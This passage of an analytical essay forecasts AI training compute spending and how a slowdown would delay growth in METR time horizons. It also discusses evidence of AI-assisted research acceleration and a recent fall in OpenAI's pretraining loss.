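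Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, forecast that growth in training spending would slow after 2025. The cost of the largest training run would rise from a few million dollars in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years, or grow 1.4x a year, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

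The first half of this forecast was good. Estimates for the largest runs of 2025 are around $400–500 million, so Cotra was off by about a factor of two after five years in which costs rose roughly a hundredfold. The predicted slowdown is harder to judge. Training budgets and the leading developers' compute bills still seem to be growing at least 3x a year, which suggests that Cotra predicted it too early, but too little is public about individual runs to confirm this.

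In 2024 one forecaster gave a 33% chance that the number of chips in a training run would grow much more slowly right after GPT-5, because a single data centre could not supply enough power. The forecaster expected GPT-5 to need about 250,000 chips and 250 megawatts, when the largest data centres seemed to draw about 150. A successor with ten times as many chips would need 2.5 gigawatts. If a data centre that size took four years to build, the number of chips would grow only 1.8x a year. After readers objected that developers could spread a run across several sites, the forecaster added a note saying the claim was probably wrong.

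OpenAI then tripled its total data centre capacity in 2025. Yet GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's training runs stopped growing for a time. Someone who judged the forecast by the size of the runs might count it as a success, although power was not why the runs stopped growing.

Edelman and Ho expected lengthening lead times to cause a slowdown. It had not appeared in OpenAI's spending by 2026 either, but their forecast runs to 2035.

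Bank and market analysts have made smaller errors in the same direction. In July 2026, for example, Morgan Stanley raised its capex forecasts by about a tenth, which is only about what capex growing 1.7x a year adds in two months. Analysts' revised forecasts still showed growth slowing, so the revisions changed the expected level of spending much more than its expected shape.

### What an extended trend can support

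Despite these errors, simple extrapolation has been fairly accurate over short periods. In May 2024 Epoch AI recommended growth of 4–5x a year as the baseline for future training compute. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, was trained with about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Growth at the recommended rate from there gives between 4.5×10²⁶ and 6.5×10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

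Epoch AI tested its trend by extending GPT-3's compute at 4x and 5x a year to GPT-4's release date. This gave 1×10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵ FLOP, close to the actual 2×10²⁵, but Epoch had chosen those rates with GPT-4 already in the data. A fairer test uses only the growth rates Epoch found among models from before GPT-3, which were 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones. Those rates give estimates for GPT-4 from 8×10²⁴ to 7×10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the actual figure but whose top is nearly nine times its bottom.

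The next table compares the forecasts that gave a level for a particular date.

| Forecast | Years ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, for mid-2025 | 1 | At most 1.3x |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024, for mid-2026 | 2 | 1.8x too high |
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, for 2020 | 2 | 5.5x too high |
| Epoch AI, 2022, for 2025 | 3 | 6x too low |
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, for 2023 | 5 | 80x too high |
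| Cotra, 2020, for 2025 | 5 | About 2x too high |

The errors are mostly larger over longer periods, except in Cotra's forecast. Six forecasts are too few to give a reliable error for each horizon, and two of them extend the same trend. OpenAI's trend also shows that two years can be too long to extend a trend if growth has just changed.

Over a year or two, extrapolation has often been more accurate than arguments about specific obstacles. Lohn and Musser reported that some experts doubted whether developers could train language models on many more chips at once than they already did. Megatron-Turing, one of the largest models of the time, had used 4,480 chips. That same year, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000. The power shortage expected after GPT-5 did not stop OpenAI from expanding either.

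A plausible reason for this is that a fast trend that has lasted for years has already continued through many shortages. When chips or power become scarce, their prices rise, and companies invest in producing more or finding substitutes. Analysts can usually see an obstacle before anyone has found a way around it, so forecasts based on obstacles tend to be too pessimistic.

The argument is much weaker when money is the constraint. Developers got past limits on power and parallel training by spending more, but they can't solve a shortage of funds that way. The S-curve, the kink and the correction all involve a limit on spending itself, so past success against technical obstacles is weak evidence of how close that limit is.

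Extrapolation remains useful for near-term levels because even an unexpected break takes time to cause a large forecast error. This applies, for example, if a forecaster extends training budgets at 3.5x a year and a kink in growth follows.

| What happens to spending | Error after one year | Error after two years |
|---|---|---|
| It stops growing halfway through the first year | 1.9x too high | 6.5x too high |
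| It stops growing at once | 3.5x too high | 12x too high |
| It halves at once and stays there | 7x too high | 25x too high |

After one year, the errors from a kink are about as large as the uncertainty in a single cost estimate. If growth instead follows an S-curve that starts at 5% of its ceiling, the forecast would be only 12% too high. A forecaster who doesn't know which shape growth will take can therefore give a useful figure for next year's largest run. By the second year, the shape matters more than anything else in the forecast.

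A correct forecast for next year does not help to date the slowdown, because steady growth, an abrupt slowdown years away and the early part of an S-curve all lead to nearly the same figure. To estimate the date, a forecaster has to look at what limits spending, such as developers' revenue and how much lenders will commit. Whether the slowdown is gradual or abrupt depends on what developers and lenders do as they approach that limit, and training budgets from the years of fast growth contain no examples of that behavior.

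## What the shape means for forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters care about training compute mainly because more of it has produced more capable models. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues expressed this relationship as a formula. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR gives each model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them as fast as they can. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded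 at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3x a year.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

The formula rests on two equations. The first links the horizon to training:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures how much the algorithms achieve with each FLOP. The product A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

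dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute developers use for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments speed up research more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve. Researchers don't appear in the equation, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the bottleneck.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate holds steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run:

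growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates for years, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. If it is, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

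They estimate γ at 0.454 and cite earlier work on OpenAI that puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95. The table applies those values to compute growth of 4x a year and to the residual rate.

| | R&D compute grows 4x a year | R&D compute grows 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithms | 3.7x | 1.4x |
| Growth of effective compute | 15x | 1.9x |
| Growth of time horizon | 3.4x | 1.35x |
| Time for the horizon to double | 7 months | 28 months |

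The first column agrees well with the measured doubling time, although the estimate of γ comes from a different set of models.

### Testing the formula on Llama and Qwen

Developers often release families of models that share algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, all with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, inferring most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in their 30 data points (R² = 0.906).

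The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained small and large versions of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the smaller ones had far more data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same accuracy in predicting text, R² rose to 0.949.

Two families are a small sample. A line that bends gently downwards fits even better than a straight one, with an R² of 0.972. If the bend is real, each further tenfold increase in compute adds less to the horizon than the last.

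A shortage of text could produce such a bend. Nesov estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* that a training run on a $140 billion system might need 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets disclosed by early 2025 held about 40 trillion. Repeating such a dataset 15 times, by which point the benefit is small, would supply 600 trillion. Developers could instead use the compute for video or for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Nesov doubted in 2025 that RL would add much beyond what a model had already learned from text, but it has since brought large gains.

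### Why later milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth starts to slow around 2028. They project a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The table above shows why the delays differ. If compute growth falls from 4x to 1.4x a year, each remaining doubling of the horizon takes 28 months instead of seven. A milestone one doubling away arrives 21 months later, and one four doublings away arrives seven years later. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it has more doublings left to reach the same milestone when compute slows.

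The same reasoning implies longer delays for work that AI does less well. METR (2026) found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, or five to seven doublings behind. If both horizons otherwise grew at the same pace, the slowdown would delay a given milestone in screen-based computer use by 9 to 12 years more than in software.

AI capability on real work may also lag behind benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work. Closing that gap would take five more doublings, which adds almost nine years to the delay.

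If returns to compute are diminishing, the delays are even longer. When Whitfill and colleagues model this with a bent line instead of a straight one, they find that a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years rather than two.

When growth is slower, measurement errors also shift forecast dates by more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size moves a forecast date by about eight months if horizons double every seven months, and by almost three years if they double every 28 months.

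### Horizons under the S-curve, the kink and the correction

On an S-curve, horizon growth slows from the start, so milestones a year or two away slip by a few months and later ones slip by more. With a kink, milestones stay on schedule until spending stops growing, and then the doubling time lengthens within a few years. If both paths end at the same ceiling, they lead to almost the same horizon, because the formula depends on how much compute a developer has reached. The horizon remains slightly longer with a kink because larger early experiments have produced better algorithms.

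The height of the ceiling has a lasting effect on the horizon. Under the formula, ten times as much R&D compute makes the horizon 7.7 times as long, which is nearly three extra doublings.

Developers would keep their existing models and algorithms after a correction, so the longest horizon wouldn't shrink with compute, as the formula predicts if taken literally. In the second equation, A keeps rising as long as anyone runs experiments. If a halved budget buys a run with 0.7 times as much compute and algorithms improve 1.5x that year, effective compute still rises by 5%. The longest horizon would then stall for about a year. Growth would stay slow afterwards if developers had cut experiments to protect their largest runs.

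However spending slows, a developer can delay the effect on capability somewhat by moving compute from experiments to training. Raising final runs from 10% to 20% of R&D compute doubles training compute (C) and cuts experiment compute (E) by a ninth. By the formula, this makes the horizon about 1.3 times as long, which is less than half a doubling.

### Time horizons in 2026

Measurements from 2026 fit poorly with the assumption that horizons grow at a constant rate. It is too early to use them to test a slowdown projected for 2028.

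Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, a gain that would have taken nine months on the old trend. But the 95% interval was very wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long.

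METR now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that measurement is becoming more difficult. Naam uses other benchmarks to reconstruct a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is already above the old trend's figure for December, but it is not a METR measurement.

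Estimates of the speed-up also differ. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about METR's enlarged set of tasks, puts the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months, or 10x growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 40% acceleration from October 2024, which would mean doubling every five months. It also finds a 90% acceleration from April 2024 in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

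Part of the earlier growth in time horizons may have been easier than it looked. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress has since sped up over that harder range, which makes the acceleration more impressive.

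Faster growth in time horizons before the slowdown could remove some of the projected delay. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. At 3.5 months per doubling, a one-month horizon would arrive in spring 2027, before compute growth slows in OpenAI's forecast, and the four-year delay would disappear. Longer horizons would still be delayed. If horizons grow 10x a year while compute grows 4x, and that relationship lasts, slowing compute growth to 1.4x a year would slow horizon growth to 1.75x.

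### Research done by AI

The second equation leaves out research labour, so it doesn't account for the possibility that AI systems speed up their own development. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms so fast that progress keeps accelerating without more hardware.

Accounting for human researchers changes the result little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could change the result much more, because better algorithms also increase the amount of research they do.

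Suppose AI did all the research and its labour grew in step with effective compute. In the version with labour, a 1% rise in labour eventually improves algorithms by 0.64%. Better algorithms make the AI workforce more productive, which improves algorithms further, and the total gain is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 2.8 times the original effect. Algorithms would then grow at 2.6 times the rate of compute instead of 0.95 times. At the residual rate, horizons would grow about 1.7x a year, well above 1.35x but much slower than before. If the 0.64 were 1 or more, each round of gains would be at least as large as the last, and a compute slowdown would no longer have to slow progress. That remains possible because the 0.64 comes from rough estimates for human researchers.

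METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but partial automation already seems to matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3x to 3x). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

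The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which use RL to learn to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI researchers had caused a second acceleration, we would expect some company to be improving four times as fast as before, but each has doubled its pace only once. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from RL a year later. In that case, compute could still be the bottleneck, and the speed-up would be weak evidence against the formula.

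Some algorithmic progress also depends on larger training runs. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), where a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. When compute stops growing, developers stop getting further gains from using such techniques at larger scales. Davidson expects this to have a small effect on self-sustaining progress, but companies have not published the data that would settle the question.

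### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

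Under standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute and data, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady compute growth should bring smaller improvements each year.

The size of the break is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an acceleration of between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how METR fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that change is less clear.

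Techkoll reports that two broader measures of capability, the ECI and METR's own index, also show no break at that date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss misses much of what makes models useful because it does not depend on the RL stage. Kaplan found that large-scale RL greatly improved capabilities while hardly changing loss. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore doesn't imply a sevenfold acceleration in time horizons.

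OpenAI may also have been catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused compute at once. This explanation fits the timing well and doesn't require AI systems to have contributed to the research. If it is right, the fast decline is temporary, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future.

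### How long progress would trail compute

If OpenAI did catch up in this way, capability can trail compute by a couple of years. A commenter on Nesov's post had predicted a similar lag for a slowdown, expecting that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress will become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger runs, and they can keep finding better algorithms for a while without more compute for experiments. The commenter also guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

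Whitfill and colleagues ignore this lag in their forecasts because they expect it to be short. Their second equation shows what that depends on. If compute for experiments stops growing, the growth rate of algorithms halves after:

1 ÷ (λ × earlier growth rate of E) years

Growth of 4x a year is a continuous rate of 1.39. If λ is 1, doubling the experiments doubles the speed of research, and algorithmic progress halves in about nine months. The commenter's two or three years would require a λ between 0.24 and 0.36, where doubling the experiments speeds up research by only 18–28%. Nobody has measured λ well enough to choose between these values. With the longer lag of two or three years, milestones soon after the slowdown would arrive closer to their original dates.

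The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a sharp cut in investment as one way AI progress could slow. Such a cut comes closest to the commenter's hypothetical pause, since companies short of money would probably stop hiring as well as buying compute. Models could still improve at a good pace for a year or more after spending fell, as developers finished runs already under way and applied research they had already done.
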